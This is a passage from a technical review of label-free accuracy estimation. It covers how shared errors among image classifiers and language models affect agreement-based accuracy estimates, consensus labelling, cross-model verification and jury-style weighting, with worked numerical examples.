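Deng, Tu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* that confidence misses an important failure, in which a model confidently assigns nearly all the shifted data to a few classes. They favour the nuclear norm of the table of predicted probabilities, which has a row for each input and a column for each class. The norm is large when predictions are both confident and spread over many classes. It was the most robust measure in their tests, but in ODP-Bench it was effective on only seven of the 29 datasets. On Camelyon17 it reached 0.63, so it may be useful in some cases where agreement predicts accuracy very poorly.

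*ALSA* (Liu, Baktashmotlagh and colleagues, 2025) predicts accuracy from the raw scores that a network computes before turning them into probabilities. The method uses labelled original data to learn which regions of the space of scores contain mostly correct answers. On one group of shifted Amazon reviews, its two versions had average errors of about 1 percentage point, compared with 5.9 for ATC. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, ATC did better, with an error of 2.3 points against 4.2 and 5.1. The two versions also differ a good deal from each other. One has an error of 0.6 points on CIFAR-10.2 and 2.8 on CIFAR-10.1, while the other has 4.2 and 1.2, and a user without labels wouldn't know which to trust.

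Another approach adds a second model that is unlikely to share the first one's errors. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation*, combine the predictions of the model under test with those of CLIP and check how well the model agrees with the combination. They then set a threshold on labelled original data, much as ATC does. Their accuracy estimates were off by an average of 6.5 percentage points over 18 kinds of shifted data, compared with 6.7 for COTT and 14.9 for plain disagreement between networks. They did not test ALine.

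Most of the method's success seems to come from the tested model's own confidence and the threshold, rather than from CLIP. When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's predictions with random ones, the average error rose only to 8.1, still slightly better than ATC's 8.5. Treating CLIP's predictions as labels gave an error of 10.3.

*STAMP* (Mahbub and Biswas, 2026) scores chest X-ray models without using shifted data. It compares a model's outputs on two successive images of the same patient with its outputs on images of different patients. The score is $1 - V_{\text{same}}/V_{\text{diff}}$, where $V_{\text{same}}$ and $V_{\text{diff}}$ are the average squared differences between outputs in the two cases. A high score means the outputs depend more on the patient than on incidental features of the image. Across 44 models and four outside X-ray collections, the score had an average rank correlation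 of 0.72 with performance, compared with 0.38 for ATC and 0.32 for agreement-on-the-line.

However, measured performance on the original X-rays was at least as good a guide as the STAMP score. On three of the collections, its correlations with performance were 0.80, 0.79 and 0.83, compared with 0.75, 0.71 and 0.76 for the score. The score did partly predict how far individual models lay above or below the line, which original performance cannot do.

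### Failures that a user could miss

The line fails most seriously when it reverses, so that models with higher accuracy on the original data have lower accuracy on shifted data. *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh and colleagues, 2022) shows that this sometimes happens in real datasets as well as in constructed worst cases. Anyone who then selects models by their original accuracy will discard those that do best on shifted data, and researchers who do this in their experiments will never see the pattern. Noisy data can also reverse the line, according to *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024).

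Whether agreement would expose a reversal depends on which models are in the collection. Imagine a task with two classes in which the background matches the correct class in 95% of the original images but only 10% of the shifted ones. Some models go by the background, so their accuracy falls from 95% to 10%. Others go by the object's shape and have 90% accuracy on both kinds of data, with independent errors. The agreement rates are:

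| Pair | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Both use background | 100% | 100% |
| Both use shape | 82% | 82% |
| One of each | 86% | 18% |

The fall in agreement within the mixed pairs is a clear warning. But if every available model uses the background, agreement doesn't fall, and the user would conclude that accuracy is still 95%. Training more networks by the same procedure would probably not help, because they are likely to learn the same clue. A few models with different training data or objectives would be more informative, even if they were less accurate.

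Baek and colleagues propose checking whether the agreement rates lie on a line before trusting the estimate. In the two cases where their method failed, Camelyon17 and the wildlife photographs, neither agreement nor accuracy lay close to a line, so the check would have flagged both without any labels. Confidence-based methods have no comparable test.

Still, the check can't detect when the correct answers change, for instance because the new hospital's doctors classify borderline tissue differently. When Lee and colleagues tested their simplified networks on Camelyon17 and on corrupted photographs from a small version of ImageNet, disagreement followed a line but test error showed no clear linear trend. They attribute this to a change in the relation between inputs and labels. Deep networks behaved differently on Camelyon17 in Baek and colleagues' experiments, so whether the check gives a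 warning can depend on the kind of model.

In Baek and colleagues' own results, the check did not detect a smaller failure. On CIFAR-10.2, agreement and accuracy each followed a line, with $R^2$ values of 0.996 and 0.999, but the two lines differ by more than chance would explain. For a network with 90% accuracy on the original images, the agreement line predicts about 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10.2, while the accuracy line gives 76%. The user would see an almost perfect fit and underestimate the error rate by about a sixth.

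## How far published models share their errors

Estimating accuracy from agreement and reusing old tests both depend on how often the models people use make the same errors. Researchers can measure this from leaderboards, which record how hundreds of published models answered the same questions. Some of these models are far too large to train a hundred times with different seeds.

Researchers who survey published models have no control over how the models were made. Two models from different companies may have learned from much the same text, or one may be a modified copy of the other, and the companies don't have to disclose either. Wrong labels can also make models look alike. Surveys are therefore much better at showing how common shared errors are than at explaining them.

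### Image classifiers

Mania, Miller and colleagues (2019) compared 66 ImageNet classifiers in *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* to explain why researchers could reuse one test set for years without ending up with models that only happened to do well on it. Part of their answer is that similar models have fewer independent chances to get a misleadingly high score. They calculated that this similarity lets researchers safely evaluate about four times as many models on the same test set.

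Across all 2,145 pairs, two models were both right or both wrong on 85% of images on average, compared with 62% if their errors had been independent. The models' average accuracy was 75.6%. Two models with exactly this accuracy that were both right or both wrong on 85% of images would both be wrong on about 17% of images, which is 69% of each model's errors. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on only 6%.

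Some images are simply hard, which could explain much of this overlap. Geirhos and colleagues could check this because they gave the same images to people and to sixteen standard networks. The images were ordinary photographs and three kinds of altered image. The table shows the average error consistency.

| Images | Between networks | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of one object, texture of another | 0.62 | 0.33 |
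| Line drawings | 0.48 | 0.32 |
| Silhouettes | 0.67 | 0.48 |
| Ordinary photographs | 0.45 | 0.37 |

The networks' errors were more alike than people's on every kind of image, although only two people were tested on ordinary photographs. Error consistency between networks and people was close to zero on the line drawings and on the images with conflicting shape and texture. If the networks had failed together only because some images are hard for anyone, people should have struggled with the same ones, so the networks must have had something in common that people lack.

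Architecture does not seem to be the main reason these networks share errors. Networks from the same family were somewhat more alike on average, but the most similar pair, with an error consistency of 0.79, came from different families and had 121 and 18 layers. CORnet-S, a network with feedback connections modelled on the primate visual system, had an error consistency of 0.71 with the standard ResNet-50 and only 0.07 with people. All of these networks were trained on ImageNet, so shared training data is an obvious possible explanation, but the survey included no networks trained on other data to test this.

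### Language models on two leaderboards

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, carried out a much larger survey with three datasets:

- 349 models from a leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts freely downloadable models. They answered 12,032 multiple-choice exam questions, most of which had ten options.
- 71 models from HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford University that includes proprietary models. They answered 14,042 exam questions with four options each.
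- 20 models that rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions. Kim and colleagues rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations by hand for comparison.

When two models both got an exam question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. The rate at which they did so, $w/s$ in the accounting identity, averaged 60% on HELM, where choosing at random among the wrong options would give 33%, and 42% on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where it would give about 13%. The rate was above the random level for every pair on Hugging Face and for 97.5% of pairs on HELM.

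On about 22% of the HELM questions, a Google model and a model from the company Writer were both wrong, and on 99.87% of those they gave the same wrong answer. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two. This pair shows that models from different companies do not always fail independently.

They then fitted a regression to find which features of a pair of models are associated with more agreement. The next table gives the agreement rates that the regression coefficients imply. "High" and "low" accuracy mean one standard deviation above and below the average. In the first four rows, the models come from different companies and, on Hugging Face, also have different base architectures.

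| Pair of models | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Both low accuracy | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| One low, one high | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Both average | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Both high accuracy | 0.45 | 0.74 |
| Both average, same company | 0.46 | 0.62 |
| Both average, same base architecture | 0.47 | – |

On HELM, how far two models share their errors depends much more on their accuracy than on whether they come from the same company. On Hugging Face, sharing a company or a base architecture matters slightly more than both models being highly accurate. Accuracy may matter less there partly because Kim and colleagues chose from the 500 most accurate models on the leaderboard, so accuracy varied less. Models of similar size also shared more errors.

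Together, the regression features accounted for 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face, 61% on HELM and 42% for the résumés.

The architecture effect is hard to interpret because many models on the Hugging Face leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of other models. Two models with the same base architecture may therefore also have started from the same weights, and the regression can't separate the effect of shared architecture from that of shared starting weights. It also treats the 60,726 Hugging Face pairs as independent observations, although each model appears in 348 of them, so the tiny standard errors understate the uncertainty in the effects.

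### Why better models might make more similar mistakes

Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more similar as their accuracy rises. They divided 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard into five groups by accuracy, and compared each model only with models from other developers in the same group. Average CAPA increased with accuracy on both hard exam questions and a collection of reasoning tasks, including in every exam subject and on most of the individual reasoning tasks.

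Better models' greater confidence cannot fully explain their higher CAPA scores. CAPA depends on the probabilities models give their answers, but similarity also rose when Goel and colleagues used hard predictions or error consistency, which ignore those probabilities. Jensen–Shannon divergence showed no clear trend, but it does not correct for accuracy.

Another possible explanation is that better models fail only on the hard questions. Suppose weak models get every question wrong half the time, independently of one another. Their error consistency is 0. Stronger models always get 80% of the questions right, but still fail independently half the time on the remaining 20%. Their average error rate is 0.1, and two such models are both wrong on 0.2 × 0.25 = 5% of questions, so their error consistency is (0.05 − 0.01)/0.09 = 0.44. The stronger models look much more alike, although their errors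 on the hard questions are still independent.

To look into this, Goel and colleagues sorted questions by how many models answered them correctly. Average similarity was about the same at every level of difficulty, rising slightly for the hardest questions, and they conclude that difficulty is not a significant confounder. This is some evidence against the explanation. A direct test would check whether better models are still more alike on questions of equal difficulty, but they averaged over models of all abilities at each level.

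Strong models may also agree more often when they are wrong because they can rule out implausible options. On a question with ten options, two weak models that guess among the nine wrong ones agree a ninth of the time. If two strong models can rule out everything except the correct answer and one plausible wrong answer, they always agree when both are wrong. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for this, since it treats all wrong answers as equally likely to be chosen.

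Label errors could produce the same trend, and neither survey tests for them. Imagine an exam with four options per question, in which 5% of the labels are wrong. The models' real mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the wrong options. When a label is wrong, two models that both know the right answer count as giving the same wrong answer. For models that really know 60% or 90% of the answers, the results are as follows:

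| Real accuracy of both models | Same wrong answer when both are marked wrong | Error consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 37% | 0.04 |
| 90% | 78% | 0.29 |

Better models make fewer real mistakes, so wrong labels account for a larger share of their apparent mistakes. In this example, a few wrong labels make agreement on shared errors rise even more steeply than in the HELM regression, although the models share no misunderstandings.

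The résumé data have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues subtract the human rating from each model's rating and correlate the differences, which gives about 0.65 for a typical pair of models. But both differences contain the same human rating. If the human and both models make independent errors of equal variance, the differences correlate at 0.5. If the models' errors have a third of the variance of the human's, the correlation rises to 0.75. So here too, more accurate models would appear to share more errors even if their errors were independent.

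The trend is well supported, since it appears in three datasets and under several measures. It is much less clear that better models are developing the same misconceptions. For someone who wants to predict a new model's failures, wrong labels are the most important alternative explanation, because they make correct answers look like failures and testing more models will seem to confirm them. Hard questions and tempting wrong options still produce real failures that a tester should know about.

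### Fifteen models on Colombian law

In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, a more recent benchmark, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested fifteen models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4, on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. The models had no internet access. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

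This figure probably isn't comparable with the 60% on HELM, which counts pairs of models. Manrique and colleagues do not explain their calculation, but they seem to mean the share of failing models that chose the most popular wrong option. If so, the figure would average 67% for two failing models that guessed at random among three wrong options, and it would be 100% whenever only one model failed.

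A majority vote of all fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with about 75% for the average model and 90.5% for the best, Gemini 3.1 Pro. Manrique and colleagues conclude that voting does not help because the models fail together. But the vote did improve on the average model, and it fell short of Gemini partly because every model's vote counted equally. A fairer comparison is with fifteen models that have the same accuracies but independent errors. A majority vote of those would be right about 98% of the time, so the shared errors lowered the vote's accuracy by about 14 percentage points.

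At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, which Manrique and colleagues take to mean that the models collectively know the answer. This is very weak evidence, because if fifteen models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right on 98.7% of questions.

They also looked for a likely cause of failure in each of the ten hardest questions, which at most one model answered correctly:

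- Two questions asked about a specific official resolution that the prompt did not include.
- One depended on a court ruling from after the models' training data ended.
- On two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models preferred a concrete answer.
- One was ambiguous, and another concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree.
- One was faulty, with an answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".
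- The other two involved a fine or recent distinction and the details of a particular case.

Experts had reviewed all the questions in several stages, so a less carefully checked exam may well contain more faulty ones. At least four of the ten failures (the missing document, the later ruling and the faulty question) reveal little about how the models reason, because any models that lacked the necessary information would fail there too, even if they had nothing else in common. These ten are the extreme cases, however. For most questions that at least one model got wrong, other models gave the right answer.

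Manrique and colleagues also grouped the models by how often they gave the same answer. The four most accurate ended up together, and Claude Opus 4.5 was closer to Gemini than to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from its own company. They infer that ability matters more than who made the model. But raw agreement rises with accuracy. Opus and Gemini are 86.9% and 90.5% accurate, so they must give the same correct answer on at least 77% of questions, whatever their errors look like. The grouping therefore doesn't show that the best models make similar mistakes.

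### Predicting shared errors from what can be observed

Someone choosing a reference model for a new language model will usually know the new model's developer and perhaps its size and architecture. The leaderboard results suggest that the developer is a weak guide. On HELM, coming from the same company raised two models' agreement on shared errors by only two percentage points. A shared base architecture is a better guide when the developer discloses it, though common ancestry may partly explain why.

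The Falcon3 models include both transformers and Mamba models, which process text differently. In a small comparison that bears more directly on architecture, Goel and colleagues compared both kinds with Llama and Mistral transformers of similar size and accuracy. For base models, which have only learned to continue text, similarity was very low, with CAPA between 0.01 and 0.06. For models trained further to follow instructions, the Falcon transformer had a CAPA of 0.17 with Llama and 0.16 with Mistral, while the Falcon Mamba model had 0.07 and 0.06.

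They suggest that architecture may matter less than training data and fine-tuning. Instruction training seems to make models more alike, and similarity also rose more steeply with accuracy among instruction-trained models, perhaps because developers use similar instruction data. But among these models, switching from a transformer to Mamba more than halved the similarity to other companies' transformers. The comparison used only one pair of Falcon models for each type of training, so it is too early to dismiss architecture.

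A different approach is to ignore what developers disclose and compare what the models write. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried this with 38 models. Each model gave 50 answers to each of 100 open-ended prompts. To compare two texts $x$ and $y$, they used a file compressor. If the texts share many patterns, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them alone. With $C$ for compressed length, the distance is

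$$\text{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}$$

If two answers compress to 100 and 120 bytes separately and 150 together, the distance is 50/120 ≈ 0.42. Some of this distance only reflects which characters the texts contain and how often. Tieman and Markou therefore shuffled the bytes of every answer at random, measured the distances again, and removed the part of the original distance that could be predicted from the shuffled distances. The remainder depends on the order of the characters, including recurring phrases and sentence patterns. They regard it as an indirect sign of how differently two models generate text.

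They then checked whether this distance predicts shared errors on ten separate benchmarks, which cover areas such as mathematics, science and law. Their measure of shared errors is the number of times two models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number of times at least one is wrong. In the notation of the accounting identity, this is $w/(e_A + e_B - s)$. They compare it with the value expected by chance:

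$$\frac{e_A e_B}{e_A + e_B - e_A e_B}\cdot h$$

Here $h$ is the probability that two wrong answers from the other 36 models coincide, averaged over the questions. Unlike CAPA, it allows for tempting wrong options. In the example with 1,000 questions and 20% error rates, the observed value is 0.09/0.28 ≈ 0.32. If $h$ is 0.6, the value expected by chance is 0.067, and the excess is about 0.27 of the largest possible excess. The correction also removes some of the effect of wrong labels, because the other models will tend to agree on the same answer that was marked wrong. But the first factor still assumes that the two models fail independently, so pairs that fail together only because some questions are hard still score above chance.

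Tieman and Markou found that models whose writing differed more tended to share fewer errors. After they removed the effects of the models' accuracies and of differences in what their answers meant, the average rank correlation was −0.216 (95% confidence interval −0.309 to −0.122). The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks but clearly distinguishable from zero on only four. Unlike Kim and colleagues, they calculated uncertainty by resampling whole models rather than pairs, which accounts for each model appearing in many pairs.

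A correlation of this size accounts for only about 5% of the remaining variation in rank. The difference between the extremes is more noticeable, with average excess agreement of 0.167 for the pairs with the most similar writing and 0.086 for the pairs with the least similar. Even the least similar pairs shared more errors than expected by chance.

How well distance predicts shared errors depends heavily on how it is measured. Differences in meaning alone predicted almost nothing, with a correlation of −0.02 after accounting for accuracy. Without the shuffling correction, the compression distance had a correlation of +0.10, which is the wrong sign, since pairs that seemed further apart shared slightly more errors. A user who relied on an ordinary text-similarity score could easily choose a worse reference model than by picking at random. The corrected distance may partly reflect whether two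 models share a developer or ancestor, which the main analysis does not control for. It would still be just as useful for choosing a reference model, because it requires no labels and no access to either model's internals.

Tieman and Markou also found that most of the variation in shared errors, between 61% and 85% depending on the benchmark, comes from differences between individual models rather than from particular pairs. Some models share errors with nearly every other model, while others share few with any. A tester could therefore compare the models already tested to learn which reference models tend to share errors with others, before measuring any similarity to the new model. A similarity measure would then have to improve on that choice, and nobody has yet tested whether it does.

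## Agreement between language models in place of labels

Developers also use agreement between language models when they have no labels, even though these models often give the same wrong answer. They use it to estimate a model's accuracy, to rank models or kinds of question, and to decide whether a particular answer is right. Shared errors affect some of these uses more than others.

The two models from the worked example, each 80% accurate, give the same answer on 81% of the questions. Their agreement is close to their accuracy only by luck, since two models with the same accuracy but unrelated errors would agree on about 65%. Agreement is safer for ranking than for estimating accuracy, because a similar bias in every estimate leaves the order unchanged. Agreement is also evidence that a single answer is right, but not proof. When the two models agree, they are right 89% of the time (720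 of 810 questions), compared with 98% if their errors were unrelated. When they disagree, model A is right only 42% of the time.

### Estimating accuracy and ranking tasks

Wasif, Sandhu and Hu (2026), in *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts*, report one of the best results for agreement. They gave eye charts to the consumer chat versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, each in a fast mode and a thinking mode, for eight combinations in total. Most of the charts show the letter E rotated to point left, right, up or down, and the model has to name each direction. Accuracy ranged from 43.0% for Gemini to 97.0% for GPT, both in fast mode.

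For each letter, Wasif and colleagues took the most common answer across all models, modes and human operators as the consensus. A cell's agreement with the consensus had a correlation of 0.998 with its accuracy, and the two rates were also close in value. GPT in fast mode agreed with the consensus on 97.2% of letters, Gemini on 44.2%, and Grok on 67.7%. Grok's accuracy was 64.1%.

This works because the consensus was mostly right. When the consensus on a letter is right, agreeing with it means being right, so a cell's agreement and accuracy can differ by at most the share of letters on which the consensus is wrong. Not every model had to be good. On the chart where every E points up, Claude and Gemini in fast mode scored 0%, while GPT got about 97% right in both modes. It probably helped that the models made different errors. Claude usually answered "down", while across all charts Gemini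 mostly answered "right" when it was wrong.

Eight cells from four models are a very small sample, and the two modes of one model are hardly independent. Each cell also contributes to the consensus used to score it. The correlation is high partly because accuracy varies by 54 points. An error of three or four points has little effect on a correlation over that range, but it could easily reverse the order of models with similar accuracies.

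*Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (Dasanaike, 2026) used agreement to rank tasks instead of models. Three language models inferred people's race, religious sect or caste from their names. The table gives the average rate at which two of the models chose the same category, and the models' average accuracy.

| People classified | Category | Accuracy | Agreement | Agreement minus accuracy (points) |
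|---|---|---|---|---|
| US local officials | Race | 86.4% | 90.4% | +4.0 |
| Voters in North Carolina | Race | 78.4% | 87.2% | +8.8 |
| Voters in Florida | Race | 75.2% | 86.4% | +11.2 |
| Voters in Alabama | Race | 73.4% | 85.7% | +12.3 |
| Voters in South Carolina | Race | 70.8% | 84.9% | +14.1 |
| People in Bihar, India | Caste | 58.2% | 46.6% | −11.6 |
| People in Lebanon | Sect | 48.3% | 58.5% | +10.2 |
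| People in Rajasthan, India | Caste | 35.0% | 30.7% | −4.3 |

Agreement and accuracy have a rank correlation of 0.98, with only Lebanon and Bihar out of order. But agreement overstates accuracy by 14 points in South Carolina and understates it by 12 in Bihar. These gaps follow from the accounting identity, because the ratio $(s+w)/e$, which rises from 0 to 2 as models share more of their errors, is about 1.5 in South Carolina and 0.7 in Bihar. In South Carolina, all three models will probably make the same error on a Black voter whose surname is more common among white voters.

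This sample is also small, and it is less varied than it looks because five of the eight settings involve race in the United States. The number of categories may also explain part of the correlation, because models that guess agree more often, and are right more often, when there are fewer categories. Dasanaike recommends agreement as an early indication of whether a task is feasible, and the evidence supports that use better than it supports using agreement to estimate accuracy.

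### Models that agree on the wrong labels

Agreement can also produce the wrong ranking. *NepPlural* (Nyachhyon, Khatiwada and Timilsina, 2026) collected YouTube comments about young people leaving Nepal. Three native speakers labelled 300 of them for the writer's stance on migration, main motive, values and emotion. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled the same comments under three procedures. The first two gave the models the same instructions but presented the comments differently, and the third also let them decline to assign a view.

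The table shows agreement as Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters. Correctness is shown as macro-F1, which gives each category a score between 0 and 1 and averages them. A category's score is high if the labeller finds most of the comments that belong to it and adds few that don't.

| Labelling procedure | Agreement among the three models | Macro-F1 of their majority vote |
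|---|---|---|
| Batches of comments, label required | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| One comment at a time, label required | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| One comment at a time, may answer "none" | 0.65 | 0.74 |

The native speakers' agreement with each other was 0.55. Someone who chose the procedure with the highest agreement between models would pick the second row, although the third gives much better labels. The native speakers judged that 39% of the comments expressed no view on migration. One, for example, suggested making a video about corruption at a development trust. Under the second procedure, the models had to assign a view to every such comment, and they often assigned the same one. On comments where the speakers saw a view, the same labels scored between 0.83 and 0.88.

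These shared errors are poor evidence of whether the models are similar. The instructions ruled out the correct answer, so adding a fourth model with a completely different design would not have helped. Once the models could answer "none", they did at least as well as an individual native speaker on comments where the other two speakers agreed.

### Whether one answer is right

A common way to judge a model's answer is to ask the model the same question several times and trust the answer if it keeps giving the same one. This is the extreme case of checking a model against a similar one, because the model repeats all its consistent mistakes. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) audited this practice using 265,000 answers from three GPT-4.1 models from 2025. The models answered each question 50 times.

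On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent, but only 36% of its consistent answers were wrong. In a smaller test of newer models, Claude Opus 4.7 was more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6, but 36% of its consistent answers were wrong, compared with 20% of Sonnet's.

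Some of this consistency has nothing to do with knowledge. When Ding shuffled the answer options, GPT-4.1's most common answer had the same content as before on only 56% of questions, and GPT-4.1 mini's on 35%. Shuffling needs no labels, so it is an easy way to detect answers that depend on position.

Asking a model from another company should help, but perhaps less than one would hope. On 46 GPQA questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong 15 times, and gave the same wrong answer in 10 of those cases. GPT-4.1 gave the same wrong answer as Sonnet 4.6 on 10 of the 14 questions both got wrong, and the same wrong answer as Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12. Given how often each model chose each letter when wrong, chance would produce matches in 31%, 38% and 27% of cases respectively. The excess for Opus is not statistically significant.

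These numbers are too small to give a reliable rate. For 10 out of 15, a 95% confidence interval runs from about 38% to 88%. All three comparisons also use the same questions and GPT-4.1 answers, and Ding suspects that a few questions are ambiguous or mislabelled. The result fits the much larger surveys of shared errors but adds little to them.

### Cross-model perplexity

Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, propose a cheaper way to consult a second model. The second model, the verifier, doesn't answer the question. Instead, they measure how unlikely it finds the answer that the first model gave:

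1. The model under test answers the question.
2. The verifier processes the question and the answer together in a single pass. This gives the probability that the verifier would have assigned to each token (a word or part of a word) of the answer, given everything before it.
3. The score is the inverse of the geometric mean of these probabilities. A high score is a warning that the answer may be wrong.

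If the answer $y$ to question $x$ has $T$ tokens and $p_v$ is the verifier's probability, the cross-model perplexity is

$$\text{CMP} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_v(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

Suppose the verifier gives the three tokens of an answer probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The score is about 1.3. If the last token is instead a date to which the verifier gives a probability of 0.01, the score rises to 5.2.

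Gorbett and Jana evaluated cross-model perplexity by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer scores higher than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Their main baseline was the average entropy of the first model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads probability over many possible next tokens. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, cross-model perplexity averaged 0.727 over 15 pairs of models, against 0.595 for the baseline. On trivia questions without a supporting text, the baseline did slightly better, at 0.779 against 0.750.

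They also compared it with other ways of using the verifier. The next table covers pairs in which the verifier's accuracy was more than five percentage points higher than the first model's.

| Method | MMLU | Trivia with a supporting text | Trivia alone | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-model perplexity | 0.749 | 0.679 | 0.761 | 0.623 |
| Verifier's entropy while reading the answer | 0.628 | 0.759 | 0.737 | 0.621 |
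| Asking the verifier whether the answer is right | 0.518 | 0.510 | 0.526 | 0.603 |
| Checking whether the verifier gives the same answer | 0.756 | 0.782 | 0.789 | 0.898 |

Plain agreement between the two models' answers was better than perplexity on all four, though it takes more compute because the verifier has to write its own answer. The advantage of agreement is largest in mathematics, where solving the problem again is far more informative than reading the other model's solution. This is probably because each step of a wrong solution can still follow plausibly from the step before.

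Cross-model perplexity does not correct for errors that both models share. If the verifier would have made the same mistake, it assigns the wrong answer a high probability and the score stays low. For one pair of models on MMLU, answers that only the first model got wrong had an average score nine times that of the other cases, which include answers that both models got wrong.

Gorbett and Jana attribute the method's worst failure to shared errors. When Qwen checked Mistral's answers to trivia questions, the AUROC was only 0.42, whereas the entropy of Mistral's own predictions reached 0.847. Shared errors cannot fully explain this failure, because Mistral's perplexity on its own answers did even worse, at 0.30, and that score involves no second model. There seems to be a problem with scoring these answers token by token, possibly because of how Mistral worded them.

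Among verifiers from a different family, one the same size as the first model worked about as well on MMLU as a much more capable one. Gorbett and Jana suggest that representational similarity might help users choose a verifier, but they haven't tested this. Such measures only weakly predict differences in behaviour between intact models, so this is far from certain to work. They also never tested a verifier less accurate than the model it checked.

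### Learning which models to trust

With more than two models, the pattern of agreement can also show which ones deserve more weight. Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues (2026), in *A Jury, Not an Electorate*, adapt Dawid and Skene's method for estimating doctors' error rates. They assume that model $i$ gives the right answer with probability $\pi_i$, its reliability, and otherwise picks one of the $m$ other candidate answers at random. They also assume that the models err independently. The method then works as follows:

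1. Collect eight answers from each model to every unlabelled question.
2. Start by assuming that every model has a reliability of 0.6.
3. For each question, calculate the probability that each candidate answer is right, given the current reliabilities.
4. Set each model's reliability to the average probability that its answers are right.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the reliabilities stop changing.
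6. On a new question, choose the candidate $v$ with the highest score $\sum_i w_i\,p_i(v)$. Here $p_i(v)$ is the share of model $i$'s answers that are $v$, and $w_i = \log\frac{\pi_i m}{1-\pi_i}$.

For example, suppose three models answer a question with four options in step 3, and two choose B and one chooses C. If each model has a reliability of 0.6, B is right with probability 0.76 and C with probability 0.17. In step 4, the two models that chose B each get a credit of 0.76, and the third gets 0.17. A model that often agrees with the others ends up with a high reliability.

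Reliable models can then outvote a less reliable majority. With four options, a model with a reliability of 0.9 has a weight of 3.3, while two models with a reliability of 0.6 each have a combined weight of 3.0.

Rozza and colleagues tested this "jury" with nine small language models on 1,560 questions:

| Method | Needs labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | No | 63.0% |
| All answers pooled with equal weights | No | 71.4% |
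| Best single model | To identify it | 75.0% |
| Pooled with weights from labelled questions | Yes | 76.2% |
| Jury | No | 76.9% |

The jury's lead over the weights from labelled questions is within the margin of error, so labels brought no measurable benefit. Most of the jury's lead over the best single model comes from 120 mathematics problems, where that model did poorly. On the two largest sets of questions, the jury and the best model were nearly tied.

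The method assumes that models make errors independently, so it does not handle shared errors. When two of these models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 42% of the time if they shared a pre-training lineage and 44% if they did not, both more than ten points above chance. Rozza and colleagues tried adding a "lure" to each question, a wrong answer that several models tend to choose. This lowered accuracy by 0.4 to 0.6 points, so they kept the independence assumption.

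The jury probably works anyway because a weighted vote depends mainly on knowing which models are better, and shared errors distort the models' ranking less than their estimated accuracy. Two related estimators that Rozza and colleagues tested ranked the nine models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.97, but overestimated their accuracy by 10 and 14 points on average. The jury is also overconfident about single answers. It gives its chosen answers an average probability of 99%, but only 77% of them are right. This is partly because it counts eight answers from one model as eight separate pieces of evidence, but the average probability is still 92% when it counts each model once.

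The three-classifier method had to assume that classifiers do better than chance. Rozza and colleagues prove that this assumption is unnecessary with three or more options, if errors really are independent. Let $x_i(v)$ be model $i$'s share of answers for option $v$ minus $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of options. Let $A_{ij}$ be the average over questions of $\sum_v x_i(v)x_j(v)$, and $A_{ijk}$ the same for three models. Then

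$$\pi_k = \frac{1}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K-2}\cdot\frac{A_{ijk}}{A_{ij}}$$

provided that models $i$ and $j$ are not exactly at chance level. With two options the formula divides by zero, which is why two classes leave the reversed solution open.

In practice, the method still depends on the assumption through its starting value. With one answer per model, the solution that fitted the unlabelled data best had an accuracy of about 9%, because it treated the strongest models as unreliable. The procedure reached this bad solution from a starting reliability of 0.3 and a good one from 0.6. With eight answers per model, the usual starting value always led to the good solution. Users can detect the bad solution without labels, because its answers rarely match the most common ones.

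### When one model marks another's answers

Developers often use a language model as a judge to mark other models' answers. In an experiment by Goel and colleagues, nine judges marked 39 models on 8,707 exam questions. The models answered each question twice, once with options and once in their own words. The judges marked the free-form answers as right or wrong without an answer key. Goel and colleagues used the multiple-choice answers to measure each model's accuracy and its CAPA similarity to each judge.

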